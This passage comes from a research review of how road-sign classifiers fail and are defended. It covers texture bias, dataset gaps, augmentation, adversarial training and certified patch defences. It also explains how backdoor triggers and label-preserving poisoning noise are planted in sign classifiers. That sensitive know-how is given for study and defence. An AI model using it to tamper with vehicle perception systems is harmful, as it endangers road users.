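The number of colourless signs needed also depends on the model. Without any penalty on large weights, one is enough in principle, because only the weights (0, 1) fit both kinds of sign. Now suppose the program minimises the average squared error over the stop signs plus 0.1 × (r² + o²). If 1 percent of the stop signs are colourless, a colourless octagon scores 0.26 and the program still misses it. At 10 percent it scores 0.55 and just passes. Someone who tried only 1 percent and saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that colour variety doesn't help, when the penalty was the reason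 1 percent wasn't enough.

The example also suggests why protection against one kind of change may not carry over to another. If an attacker can change each input by up to ε, the score falls by at most ε(|r| + |o|), so the weights that best withstand small changes are those with the smallest absolute sum, (0.5, 0). A classifier with these weights relies entirely on red, so it fails completely on a repainted sign. Hosseini and Poovendran's adversarially trained network, which failed on recoloured images, may have had a similar problem, although nobody has checked what it relied on.

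D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the usual kind but behave differently on other kinds of data. Every pair of weights with 2r + o = 1 is such a model. All of them score 100 percent on a test set of ordinary stop signs, so a developer who picks one by its test accuracy can't tell whether it needs the colour or the shape.

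### Whether the data are to blame

Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, disputes the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. Her subject is harm to people, but the reasoning carries over to rare kinds of sign. She argues that some design choices are better than others and that changing them can be less of a burden than collecting comprehensive data. According to FinRegLab's summary, which has the same title, better data can't be the whole answer because real data are messy and nobody can foresee every feature that will cause trouble. The summary lists length of training as a choice that can affect accuracy for under-represented groups. Nakkiran's black and white squares are an extreme case, since the network was robust after one pass and fragile after twenty.

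There is also a serious case that the root of the problem is the data. In the two-feature example, the original data doesn't determine whether colour or shape makes a stop sign. Changing the penalty or the scaling only replaces one arbitrary answer with another, but adding a colourless stop sign with the right label settles the question. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every learning method, so in their Gaussian setting only more data can help. Ilyas and colleagues made networks more robust by changing only the training data. They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images so that only the features used by an adversarially trained network still predicted the label. Standard training on these images produced networks with considerable resistance to attack, including with other architectures. That shouldn't have happened if the architecture or the training method were the root of the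 problem.

The last experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because an adversarially trained model determined which features the new images kept, so the images carried over the effects of that earlier training. The lower bound covers one artificial dataset, and in the same paper a rounding step removes the need for extra examples in another. The argument from missing information is harder to answer. A designer can supply the information by other means, such as leaving out the colour input, but only by knowing in advance which cue will fail. That is easy for a repainted stop sign but much harder for a sign with a leaf, a shadow and a faded face all at once, where varied images are probably the safer way to supply the information.

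The data determine which classifiers look equally good, and the model determines which of them the developer gets. Saying that either one caused a blind spot makes sense only in comparison with a stated alternative, such as the same network trained on more varied signs.

### From toy models to road signs

The experiments behind these accounts used digits, small photographs, ImageNet pictures and artificial data, and none used road signs. Most of their perturbations changed every pixel slightly, whereas a sticker changes a few pixels a lot.

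The linear sum also applies, roughly, to stickers. A sticker over 5 percent of a 32 × 32 crop covers about 154 of the crop's 3,072 numbers. If it can move each number by half the colour range and the weights there average 0.01, the score can shift by 154 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.77, nearly as much as from an invisible change to the whole picture. The shift can be larger where the weights are largest. This fits the sticker team's experience that position mattered, without assuming anything about which objects the patches resemble.

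Proofs of this kind can establish that something is possible or impossible under stated conditions. A classifier with perfect test accuracy can depend on colour alone, and in some settings no method can produce a robust classifier from a small dataset. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee robustness. These proofs can't establish how often a particular network will misread a faded sign, because that depends on its weights and on how signs fade. Most of them also concern the worst change an attacker could choose, rather than natural changes such as snow.

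A single failure is also not enough to identify the cause. The networks in the GTSRB competition may have misclassified the washed-out diamond because they had seen too few overexposed signs, because they had given colour too much weight, or both. It is equally unclear why infrared patterns found using a small network also worked on larger ones. They could have exploited fragile features in the German images or similar overlaps inside the networks. These explanations may not be separate, since Stevinson and colleagues' results suggest that the data help to produce those overlaps.

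Some of the accounts make predictions that researchers could test on signs. If GTSRB is full of useful but fragile patterns, a network trained on perturbed German signs with the wrong labels should still classify unaltered ones correctly. If a sign classifier's errors are bugs specific to one trained network, as Nakkiran describes, they should disappear when someone retrains the same network from new random weights. Outsiders can't run either test on a production car.

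## Training experiments that change the data

Researchers can test whether a blind spot comes from the training images by training the same architecture on two different sets of images and comparing the mistakes. If nothing else changes, the images must account for any difference larger than the usual variation between training runs. The best-controlled experiments of this kind used photographs of animals and everyday objects. Studies of road signs have usually changed something else too, such as the test images or the list of labels.

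### Texture against shape

In ordinary photographs, an object's outline and surface point to the same label, since a cat has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with a cue-conflict test. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. For that image, "cat" counts as a shape choice and "elephant" as a texture choice. The score leaves out all other answers:

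shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

People scored 95.9 percent. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, scored 22.1 percent, and three other standard networks scored between 17.2 and 42.9 percent.

The team then repainted every ImageNet training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This kept most of the outlines, but texture no longer helped to predict the label. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81 percent. The architecture was the same, so the preference for texture had come from the original photographs.

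Geirhos and colleagues also tested a modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels and couldn't relate distant parts of an object. Its five best guesses included the true label for 70 percent of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 10 percent when the researchers trained and tested it on the repainted version. Small patches of texture are therefore enough to label most ordinary photographs, and a network gains little by also learning the outline.

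ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76.1 to 60.2 percent when it was trained only on repainted images. Training on both sets and then again on ordinary photographs raised it to 76.7 percent. The network trained only on repainted images did better on nearly every distortion tested, including noise and contrast changes, although its training had included none of them. But it did worse on blurred images, and distant road signs are often blurred.

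### Augmentation without paintings

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, got part of the same effect from simple changes to ordinary photographs. They trained ResNet-50 repeatedly, adding one change at a time:

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
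| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + the same distortions on more images | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + training for three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The network in the last row was trained for a different length of time, so only the rise to 55.2 percent is due to the images alone. Even the final network was far from human performance. It chose the shape for 38.3 percent of all the test images and the texture for 23.3 percent, and gave another answer for the rest.

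Cropping had a large effect because the standard method cuts out a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8 percent of its area. On a tightly framed stop sign, a crop that small would often contain red paint and part of a letter but none of the outline. Training a network to label such crops "stop" teaches it to recognise the sign without the octagonal outline. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 percent but lowered its accuracy from 76.6 to 70.7 percent. A developer who chose the more accurate network would get the one with the stronger texture bias.

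The architecture doesn't prevent a network from learning shapes. Hermann and colleagues also trained networks on pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. When the large letter was the label, the networks learned to name it at least as accurately as they learned to name the small one.

It is hard to predict how far the benefit of augmentation extends. Rotating the photographs by 90, 180 or 270 degrees left the shape bias almost unchanged, at 19.4 percent. But Hermann and colleagues cite a finding by Hosseini's group that a network trained with photographic negatives of some classes could recognise negatives of another class it had seen only in ordinary pictures. If this holds for signs, a developer might not need a recoloured example of every sign to make a network less dependent on colour.

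Road signs have little texture, so these experiments don't show which cue a sign classifier uses. A comparable test for signs might put the colours of one sign on the outline of another. The experiments do show that changing the training images can make a network rely on a different cue, and that its accuracy on ordinary pictures may hardly change or even fall as a result.

### What sign collections leave out

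Researchers who keep only the 16 most frequent of LISA's 47 sign types drop the other 31. A network trained on the rest will mislabel every sign of a dropped type unless it can reject an image. The researchers normally drop those types from the test set too, so the reported accuracy doesn't reflect these errors. Dropping types can also make a weak cue look reliable. For example, if the dropped types include the only other red signs, redness alone will identify a stop sign in the remaining data.

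Repeated frames of the same sign make a dataset look more varied than it is. GTSRB's training set has about 900 images per class on average, but with 30 frames of each sign, those images show only about 30 physical signs. Thirty frames of a faded sign give the network different distances and angles but only one example of fading. The same is true of a sticker or a patch of dirt.

Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues found in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions* (2022) that the list of classes also affects which signs are easy to attack. They trained 11 networks on GTSRB and pasted ordinary-looking stickers onto images of five kinds of sign, matching each sticker's brightness, contrast and blur to the image. Up to five randomly placed stickers, covering up to about a fifth of the sign, barely lowered accuracy. The 2017 sticker experiment lacked this comparison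 with arbitrary stickers.

The team then had a program try each sticker in 100 random positions and keep the sticker and position that raised the networks' loss most. Two or three stickers placed this way cut accuracy on the children-crossing sign to nearly zero. The 30 km/h sign was the easiest to attack and the stop sign the hardest. In videos filmed while driving towards real signs from 50 metres away, the tested networks correctly labelled the stickered 30 km/h sign in 0.7 percent of frames and the stickered stop sign in every frame.

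Bayzidi and colleagues attribute the difference to the other signs in GTSRB. Only the first digit separates a 30 km/h sign from an 80 km/h sign, so covering it removes the only useful cue. No other sign in the collection is an octagon or has the word STOP, so a network can still use one of these cues when a sticker hides the other. If this is right, adding another red octagon with a different word could make the stop sign easier to attack. The team did not test this by changing the set of signs and retraining.

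Stickers computed with the 2017 method, RP2, also failed to fool the network in their stop-sign road test. RP2 had usually fooled the network that its creators trained on German signs, but that network had a different architecture as well as different training images. It is therefore unclear from these two results whether the data or the architecture explains the different outcomes.

### New regions and rare signs

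To test models in places missing from their training data, Zhao and colleagues used ten existing collections as targets. For each regional target, they took the collection and every other image from that region out of their million-image training set, retrained each model, and tested it on the target. One target was a worldwide collection with no single region to remove, so they removed only the collection.

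ResNet-50 scored 89.0 percent on average. It did best on signs from Belgium (95.1 percent) and Germany (94.9), and worst on those from Poland (84.6) and Slovenia (85.0). On American signs it scored 90.7 percent. The held-out regions in the table are individual countries, so the model tested on German signs had probably still trained on similar ones from neighbouring countries. This makes the test easier than training on European signs and testing on those from a country with its own designs.

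The published tables have no matching runs with the region left in, so it is uncertain how much removing it lowers accuracy. ConvNeXt-Small, a newer convolutional network, allows a rough comparison. In this benchmark, it scored 94.4 percent on GTSRB without German training images, compared with 99.9 percent in *Synset Signset Germany* after training on GTSRB itself. But the benchmark's version used 454 labels instead of 43, and its training settings differed, so missing German images may explain only part of the gap.

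In the regional tests, unlike the ordinary test, the model couldn't score well by recognising a post and background from its training images, because none of those images came from the target collection. Zhao and colleagues' main split kept each picture and its augmented copies on the same side, but it could still separate neighbouring frames of one physical sign.

ResNet-50 was less accurate on rare signs, scoring 92.6 percent on the benchmark's full test set but 83.8 percent on classes with fewer than 40 test images. Every class had the same proportion of training to test images, so these rare classes had fewer than about 180 training images each, including augmented copies. CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, scored 92.9 percent on the same classes. But CLIP differs from ResNet-50 in both architecture and earlier training data, so the improvement can't be credited to either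 alone.

None of these scores is for stop signs alone. Stop signs vary less between countries than most signs do, so recognition of them may transfer better than the averages suggest, except where the word or the outline changes.

### Rendered German signs

*Synset Signset Germany* describes a way to get more varied sign images than roadside filming provides. The researchers trained an image-generating network on more than 200 worn signs, then used it to add wear to clean drawings of 211 German sign types. They faded the colours by random amounts and added dirt and rectangular marks like those left by old stickers. They then rendered each sign under one of 327 lighting environments and placed a tree that could cast a shadow on the sign in three quarters of the images.

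The comparison of training sets used ConvNeXt-Small and the 43 sign types that also appear in GTSRB. CATERED, an older set of computer-generated signs, was a second synthetic source.

| Training images | Accuracy on GTSRB | Accuracy on Synset |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 99.9% | 89.4% |
| Synset | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| CATERED | 76.4% | 50.0% |

Replacing real training images with Synset lowers accuracy by 1.2 percentage points according to the paper's text, but by 1.6 according to its table. Even a drop this small means many more errors. On GTSRB's 12,630 test images, 99.9 percent accuracy means about 13 errors and 98.3 percent means about 215.

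This is still a good result for a network trained without any real photographs of signs. Its training set had about 17,200 images (500 per type, with a fifth held back), fewer than half as many as GTSRB's. But every image showed a sign with its own pattern of wear, whereas GTSRB's training images show only about 1,300 physical signs. This greater variety probably made up for much of the difference in the number of images.

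The comparison with CATERED shows how much the content of synthetic images matters. Synset's advantage of more than 20 points probably comes from its realistic wear, according to the paper, but the two sets also differ in other ways, such as lighting and camera effects. Training with the wear switched off would have separated its effect from those of the other differences. The training settings could also differ slightly, because the team chose the best of three learning rates (the size of each training step) for each training set.

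The results don't show whether training on worn signs helps a classifier recognise them on real roads. Testing that would require real photographs of faded and stickered signs.

### More images of altered signs

A developer might also try to cover every kind of damage by collecting more pictures. Rubio, Demoor and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Traffic Sign Recognition to Image Alteration*, varied both the number of GTSRB images per class and the share that were altered. They added a coloured shape covering 1 to 10 percent of the sign to each altered image, and multiplied the image's brightness, saturation and contrast by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7.

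The experiments tested a small convolutional network and three older classifiers: a support vector machine, a random forest and linear discriminant analysis. The older classifiers used descriptions of edge directions computed from greyscale images, while the network took colour images. Differences between the network and the older classifiers therefore reflect the input as well as the model, but each classifier's own results show the effect of changing the data.

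With 30 percent of the images altered, all four classifiers stopped improving noticeably at 100 to 120 images per class. The support vector machine reached that point at about 40 when no images were altered. With 15 percent altered, it needed about ten times as many images to regain its earlier accuracy, and when more than 15 percent were altered, it never did. The random forest and linear discriminant analysis never regained their accuracy on unaltered signs.

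Rubio and colleagues altered the images before dividing them into training and test sets, so the test became harder whenever the training set became more varied. Accuracy could therefore fall even if the altered training images were helping. To measure their benefit, the researchers would have needed to train the same classifier with and without altered images, then test both versions on the same set of altered signs.

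Repeated frames could also explain part of the plateau. In a class with 30 physical signs, 20 randomly chosen images show about 15 of them, while 120 images show nearly all 30. Further images mostly add views of signs already shown. The limit of 100 to 120 images may therefore be specific to GTSRB, and accuracy might keep improving past it in a collection with more physical signs.

Bayzidi and colleagues suggest adding their stickered images to the training set but did not try it. The shadow and patch experiments described earlier did retrain networks on the same kind of change used in testing. Retraining made attacks less successful, but a search could still find many shadows that fooled the retrained networks. More varied training images seem to help most with random changes, and are less reliable against an attacker who can keep searching for changes the images don't cover.

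### Backdoors

Someone who controls the training data can also plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a wrong answer when the input contains a chosen mark, called the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, demonstrated this on handwritten digits and then on American road signs. They trained a network that remained accurate on clean signs but misread stop signs that carried a small sticker.

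To create a backdoor, an attacker can choose almost any sticker and train the network to respond to it. A common method is to add pictures of stop signs with that sticker to the training set and label them as another sign. The stickers in the 2017 experiment by Eykholt and colleagues instead exploited weaknesses that a network already had, so a program had to compute their positions and colours.

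Adding a third input, s, to the earlier example of a classifier that uses redness and shape shows why ordinary tests miss a backdoor. Let s be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let t be its weight. The attacker wants a score of 1 for a clean stop sign and 0 for one with the trigger:

2r + o = 1

2r + o + t = 0

Setting t to −1 satisfies both equations, whatever the values of r and o. On a clean sign, s is 0 and the trigger's weight has no effect, so the classifier gives the same answers as one without a backdoor. Testing on clean signs therefore cannot reveal the backdoor, however many signs the test set contains.

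More clean training images might not remove the backdoor, because they have s = 0 and so don't directly change t. Correctly labelled stop signs with the trigger would move t back towards zero, but the developer would need to know what the trigger looked like or include something similar by chance.

Gu and colleagues were concerned about people who pay someone else to train a network or who adapt one that is already trained. The network they receive performs well on their own images, so they may have no reason to suspect it. The attack requires access to training, so a passer-by with a sticker could not use it against an ordinary car. But once the network has been trained this way, anyone who knows the trigger can use it without technical skill.

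### Poisoned training sets

Data poisoning means tampering with training images to damage the resulting network. A backdoor affects only inputs with the trigger, but poisoning can also lower accuracy on every kind of sign. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong, 2025) tested such an attack with ResNet-18, a small standard network, on GTSRB and a Chinese collection.

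The attack adds faint noise to the training images but leaves their labels correct. An ordinary adversarial perturbation raises the loss, whereas this noise lowers it:

minimise over θ and δ: L(f(x + δ; θ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the network's weights and δ for the noise. A program alternates between adjusting the noise and adjusting the weights until the network labels 99 percent of the training images correctly. Hapuarachchi and colleagues used one noise pattern for each class, so every stop sign carried the same faint pattern. A network can then get nearly every training label right by learning the noise patterns instead of the signs, but real signs don't have these patterns.

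The strongest noise, which could change each colour value by up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, reduced accuracy on clean German signs from 99.90 to 10.6 percent. Noise with a limit of 4 was barely visible and reduced accuracy to 52.10 percent.

The attack worked only when the whole training set was poisoned. With 95 percent poisoned, accuracy stayed above 90 percent, because the network could not use the noise to label the remaining clean images. GTSRB's repeated frames of each physical sign may have helped keep accuracy high. The researchers split GTSRB's original training set into 31,367 images for training and 7,842 for testing. If the split was random, each physical sign had about 24 frames in the new training set. With a random 5 percent of images left clean, about 71 percent of those signs would still have at least one clean frame (1 − 0.95²⁴). The test set would also contain other frames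 of the same signs, so accuracy on new signs might have been lower.

Data augmentation restored most of the accuracy lost to the attack. Greyscale conversion alone, which disrupts noise that differs between the colour channels, restored accuracy to over 99 percent for the two weaker versions of the attack. Against the strongest version, the team also varied brightness and hue and added negative images, which restored accuracy to 96.05 percent. Adversarial training reached 91.52 percent. Every experiment used ResNet-18, so the recovery came from changes to the images and the training procedure, not the architecture.

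A practical limitation of this defence is that the developer needs clean, labelled images to know when to stop adding data. Its program keeps adding transformed copies of the training images until accuracy on a clean set reaches a chosen target. The team had 7,842 clean images. Moving about a fifth of them into the training set would have made roughly 5 percent of it clean. Based on the study's results, that would probably have been enough to defeat most of the attack without any augmentation.

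## Training experiments that change the model

The reverse experiment keeps the training images fixed and changes the architecture or the training method. For years, this comparison was difficult in research on signs because each well-known network had its own dataset. Researchers trained LISA-CNN on American signs and GTSRB-CNN on German ones, so when an attack worked better on one network, the cause could have been the network or the images.

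### Eight networks on two datasets

Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, broke up these pairs. They trained eight architectures on LISA's 16 most frequent classes and again on GTSRB, always with 32 × 32 images and the same training settings. Three of the architectures are standard in sign research:

- CNNsmall is LISA-CNN from the sticker experiment, with about 0.74 million weights.
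- CNNlarge is GTSRB-CNN, with about 16.6 million.
- CNN-STN has about 0.86 million and includes a spatial transformer, a component that learns to shift, rotate and rescale the picture before the rest of the network labels it.

The other five (ResNet18, DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetv2 and ShuffleNetV2) are general-purpose image classifiers. On clean test images, the eight networks scored between 99.3 and 99.9 percent on LISA and between 96.1 and 99.4 percent on GTSRB.

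The attack works in two passes, like the sticker team's RP2, and the program randomly rotates, shifts and brightens the image during the second. The researchers made an inconspicuous and a visible version for each network. For the inconspicuous one, they penalised differences between the three colour channels of the perturbation δ:

(δR − δG)² + (δR − δB)² + (δG − δB)²

This sum is zero for black, white and every grey, so a program that keeps it small produces marks that look like dirt or graffiti. The visible version leaves the penalty out of the second pass, so its marks can be brightly coloured.

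In digital tests on a stop sign and a speed-limit sign, CNNsmall was the easiest network to fool. MobileNetv2 and ShuffleNetV2 resisted both versions, while ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 were the weakest of the general-purpose networks. Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that the standard sign networks are significantly more vulnerable than general ones, and that researchers should test new attacks on a wider range of networks. Their conclusion is a problem for the shadow, leaf, snowball and infrared studies, which all relied on LISA-CNN. But the digital results are each network's confidence in its label for single pictures, not success rates over many. Some networks trained on GTSRB also mislabelled the clean pictures, and CNNlarge's top label for one of them had a confidence of only 8 percent.

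The researchers then printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and filmed them while moving a camera closer. They did this only for the three sign networks, so they did not physically test the claim about general-purpose networks. The table shows how often each network gave the label the attacker had chosen. None of the networks gave that label to the clean sign.

| Network | LISA, inconspicuous | LISA, visible | GTSRB, inconspicuous | GTSRB, visible |
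|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNsmall | 100% | 100% | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| CNNlarge | 52.01% | 61.0% | 2.71% | 4.62% |
| CNN-STN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

On both datasets, the visible attack succeeded at least as often as the inconspicuous one. Nearly all the other results depended on the combination of network and images. On LISA, the inconspicuous attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the architecture. Against CNNsmall, it fell from 100 percent on LISA to under 2 percent on GTSRB. CNNsmall and CNNlarge were harder to fool on GTSRB than on LISA, but CNN-STN was much easier to fool with the visible attack. Network size doesn't explain the pattern, because CNNsmall and CNN-STN have almost the same number of weights.

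Pavlitska and colleagues suspect that the LISA models are more vulnerable because LISA is the smaller dataset, with 6,834 images to GTSRB's 51,839. The datasets also differ in their classes and cameras, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of size.

The zeros for CNN-STN also need careful interpretation. Its perturbations were almost invisible, although in digital form they produced a speed-limit label on LISA with over 99 percent confidence. Printing or photographing the sign may have removed them, and if so, a stronger perturbation might have worked. A zero also doesn't mean the network labelled the sign "stop", because an attack counts as failed if it produces any wrong label other than the chosen one. Each cell of the table describes a single printed sign.

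### Adversarial training

A developer can also keep the architecture and change what the training program minimises. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst small change to each image:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the program searches for a good answer, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random perturbation within the limit and repeats one step:

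δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

At each step, the program moves every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss, as in the fast gradient sign method, and "clip" reduces any total change larger than ε to ε. With a common setting of ε = 0.03 and α = 0.006, a change can reach the limit in five steps, and the program usually takes about ten. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Because the weights have changed, it has to search again for the next batch.

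Adversarial training with ten search steps per weight update takes about 11 times as much gradient computation as ordinary training. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, reduce this by perturbing only 20 to 30 percent of each batch. They choose the images for which a harmless edit, such as a flip or a crop, changes the network's scores most relative to the size of the edit. At 20 percent, training takes about 3 times as much gradient computation as ordinary training, plus the computation needed to choose the images. On handwritten digits and small photographs, their networks were at least about as robust as networks trained with every image perturbed. They did not test road signs, where a flip can change the meaning by turning "keep right" into "keep left".

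The other drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary images. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) measured this on GTSRB with two classifiers, YOLOv5-cls and ViT-small. They also tested both classifiers on signs with the kind of computed shadows that Zhong and colleagues introduced, which neither had seen in training.

| Network | Clean signs, ordinary training | Clean signs, adversarial training | Shadowed signs, ordinary training | Shadowed signs, adversarial training |
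|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-cls | 95% | 74% | 56% | 69% |
| ViT-small | 96% | 68% | 23% | 60% |

With adversarial training, ViT-small lost 28 points of accuracy on clean signs and gained 37 on shadowed ones, so its overall accuracy would rise only if attackers had shaded more than about 43 percent of the signs it classified. The break-even point for YOLOv5-cls is about 61 percent, and no road has close to either share of attacked signs.

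Adversarial training can reduce accuracy by much less than 20 to 30 points. In the poisoning experiments by Hapuarachchi and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 98.87 percent on clean German signs, even though it had learned from poisoned images. Ordinary training on clean data gave 99.90 percent. The studies differed in their networks and test images, and probably in the strength of the perturbations used in training. Stronger perturbations (a larger ε) generally reduce accuracy more, so a single figure for the accuracy lost to adversarial training on signs would be misleading.

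### Changes that lie outside the limit

Adversarial training prepares a network for perturbations no larger than ε, but most of the changes that matter for stop signs are far larger. With ε = 0.03, each colour value can change by at most about 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Repainting the example sign from red (180, 30, 40) to blue (30, 70, 160) changes the red channel by 150, nearly 20 times the limit. A black sticker on a white letter changes all three channels by 255. Even rotating the sign can replace a red pixel with a white one at the edge of a letter, which changes the green channel by 225.

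A sticker can still be a larger change than those used in training when we measure total size instead of the largest single change. If all 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 crop move by 0.03, the L2 norm of the change is 0.03 × √3072, or about 1.7. A sticker that covers 5 percent of the crop and moves its 154 values by half the colour range has an L2 norm of about 6.2. The training loss doesn't measure how the network responds to changes that large.

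Some protection may still carry over, as it did for the shadows, but adversarial training helped little with Hosseini and Poovendran's recoloured photographs or Robey's bright signs.

The formula doesn't require the changes to the image to be small. A developer can replace the limit on ‖δ‖ with a set of stickers, hues or rotations and train on the worst member of that set. But the developer has to know the set in advance, and the worst member is harder to find. Rotating a sign moves edges from pixel to pixel, so the loss can have many separate peaks, and a program that climbs the nearest one may miss the highest. This is one reason to try several random rotations and keep the worst, as Engstrom and colleagues did.

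### Training a network to work under masks

In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to handle patches and obtained a mathematical guarantee. They started from PatchCleanser, an existing defence that works with any classifier. PatchCleanser blacks out part of the image with a square mask in 36 different positions, chosen so that wherever a small patch appears, at least one position hides it completely. It then compares the network's labels under all 666 single masks and pairs of masks.

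If the network labels a clean sign correctly under all 666 mask combinations, the defence returns the right label for every possible patch of that size. One of the masks hides the patch, and the network then gives the right label whatever second mask the program adds. A wrong label can't pass the same test, because one of the second masks will hide the patch and bring back the right label.

With ordinary training, this guarantee covered almost no German signs, and none of the 651 speed-limit images. A small convolutional network misclassified about 3 percent of images when a mask covered the edge of the picture, but 50 to 59 percent when it covered the centre, because it hid the digits or symbol. Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images with two masks already in place, with one near the centre more than half the time, and did not change the defence itself.

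| Network and training | Clean signs, with defence | Guaranteed correct | Patched signs, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Small network, masked | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, masked | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

The masked training itself reduced accuracy only slightly, but the defence reduced it more. An ordinary ResNet-50 without any defence scored 99.2 percent on clean signs, 5.5 points more than the protected one. Without the defence, the training didn't reliably improve accuracy on patched signs. It lowered the small network's accuracy from 76.1 to 70.0 percent and raised ResNet-50's from 76.6 to 80.7 percent.

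The guarantee applies to one square patch covering 2.4 percent of the image. The stickers that have fooled networks on real stop signs were larger, and there was usually more than one. Saxena and colleagues trained each network once, tested 2,000 images and used only digital patches. They don't report results for stop signs separately. Those results might be better than average, because a central mask hides the word but leaves the octagon visible.

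### LAMDA

An ordinary label such as "Class 14" gives a network no information about the sign's red colour or eight sides, and the loss treats "speed limit 60" and "stop" as equally wrong answers for a 50 km/h sign. LAMDA, a training method from August 2026, adds written descriptions. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) used a vision-language model, which handles images and text together, to write sentences describing the training signs' shape, colours, border and symbols. A second, frozen model turned the descriptions and the class names into lists of numbers, in which similar phrases get similar numbers.

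Training then minimises three losses together:

L = L(label) + λ · L(description) + μ · L(name)

Training uses three losses. The first is the usual one. The second compares the network's internal features for an image with the descriptions of all the classes and is low when the right description matches best. The third is lower when the network gives somewhat higher scores to classes with similar names, such as two speed limits. All training images are clean. The descriptions are needed only during training, so the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

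Tying features to a full description is meant to make them harder for a shadow or sticker to disturb than features that only have to separate 43 labels. The training does not guarantee this, because every stop sign has the same target numbers and a network that detected only redness could still learn to produce them. A control experiment provides evidence that the text matters. The real text raised ResNet-18's accuracy on shadowed German signs by 12.5 points, while irrelevant text in place of the descriptions and names lowered it by 6.4.

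The researchers tested four networks on three attacks: computed shadows, simulated sunlight and headlights, and RP2 stickers. These are the accuracies with ordinary training and then with LAMDA:

| Dataset and network | Shadows | Light | RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 61.4%, 73.9% | 75.8%, 79.4% | 50.4%, 54.8% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-34 | 56.7%, 65.9% | 73.8%, 76.1% | 55.3%, 60.4% |
| GTSRB, Swin-T | 71.1%, 74.4% | 75.6%, 76.6% | 66.9%, 69.1% |
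| GTSRB, ViT-B/16 | 68.1%, 76.3% | 71.1%, 75.4% | 58.9%, 60.8% |
| LISA, ResNet-18 | 61.6%, 66.3% | 48.4%, 50.9% | 51.5%, 55.1% |
| LISA, ResNet-34 | 58.4%, 64.8% | 42.3%, 55.5% | 56.8%, 64.6% |
| LISA, Swin-T | 60.5%, 65.1% | 40.8%, 52.1% | 53.0%, 55.1% |
| LISA, ViT-B/16 | 60.2%, 70.3% | 43.3%, 44.7% | 43.6%, 46.5% |

LAMDA raised accuracy in all 24 cases. The two gains the paper highlights, 12.5 and 13.2 points, are the largest, and the median is about 4.3. Each of the nine other defences lowered accuracy in at least one case, but some beat LAMDA in particular cases. Reducing the number of colour levels raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on German signs with RP2 stickers by 9 points, compared with 1.9 for LAMDA. A developer worried about only one kind of attack might do better with a simple filter.

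The researchers left adversarial training, the most obvious alternative, out of the comparison because they included only methods that train on clean images. The attacks were also easier to resist than they could have been, because the team computed all of them on GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN and then showed the same images to the other networks. An attacker who targeted a LAMDA network directly would probably do better, but the researchers left that test to future work.

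The results on clean German signs look odd. With LAMDA, all four networks scored 99.99 percent, which is about one error in the whole GTSRB test set and well above the 99.71 percent on the public leaderboard. The ordinary ResNet-18 scored only 96.0 percent, although Pavlitska and colleagues got 99.2 percent from the same architecture with small images. A weak baseline would make any improvement look larger, so the gains need to be replicated independently.

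In the only physical test, the researchers stuck two printed bars over about 19 percent of a 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances. Across the four networks, ordinary training gave 6 correct labels out of 16 and LAMDA gave 12. The furthest photograph was taken from 4.6 metres, a distance a car at 30 mph covers in about a third of a second.

### Voting between different networks

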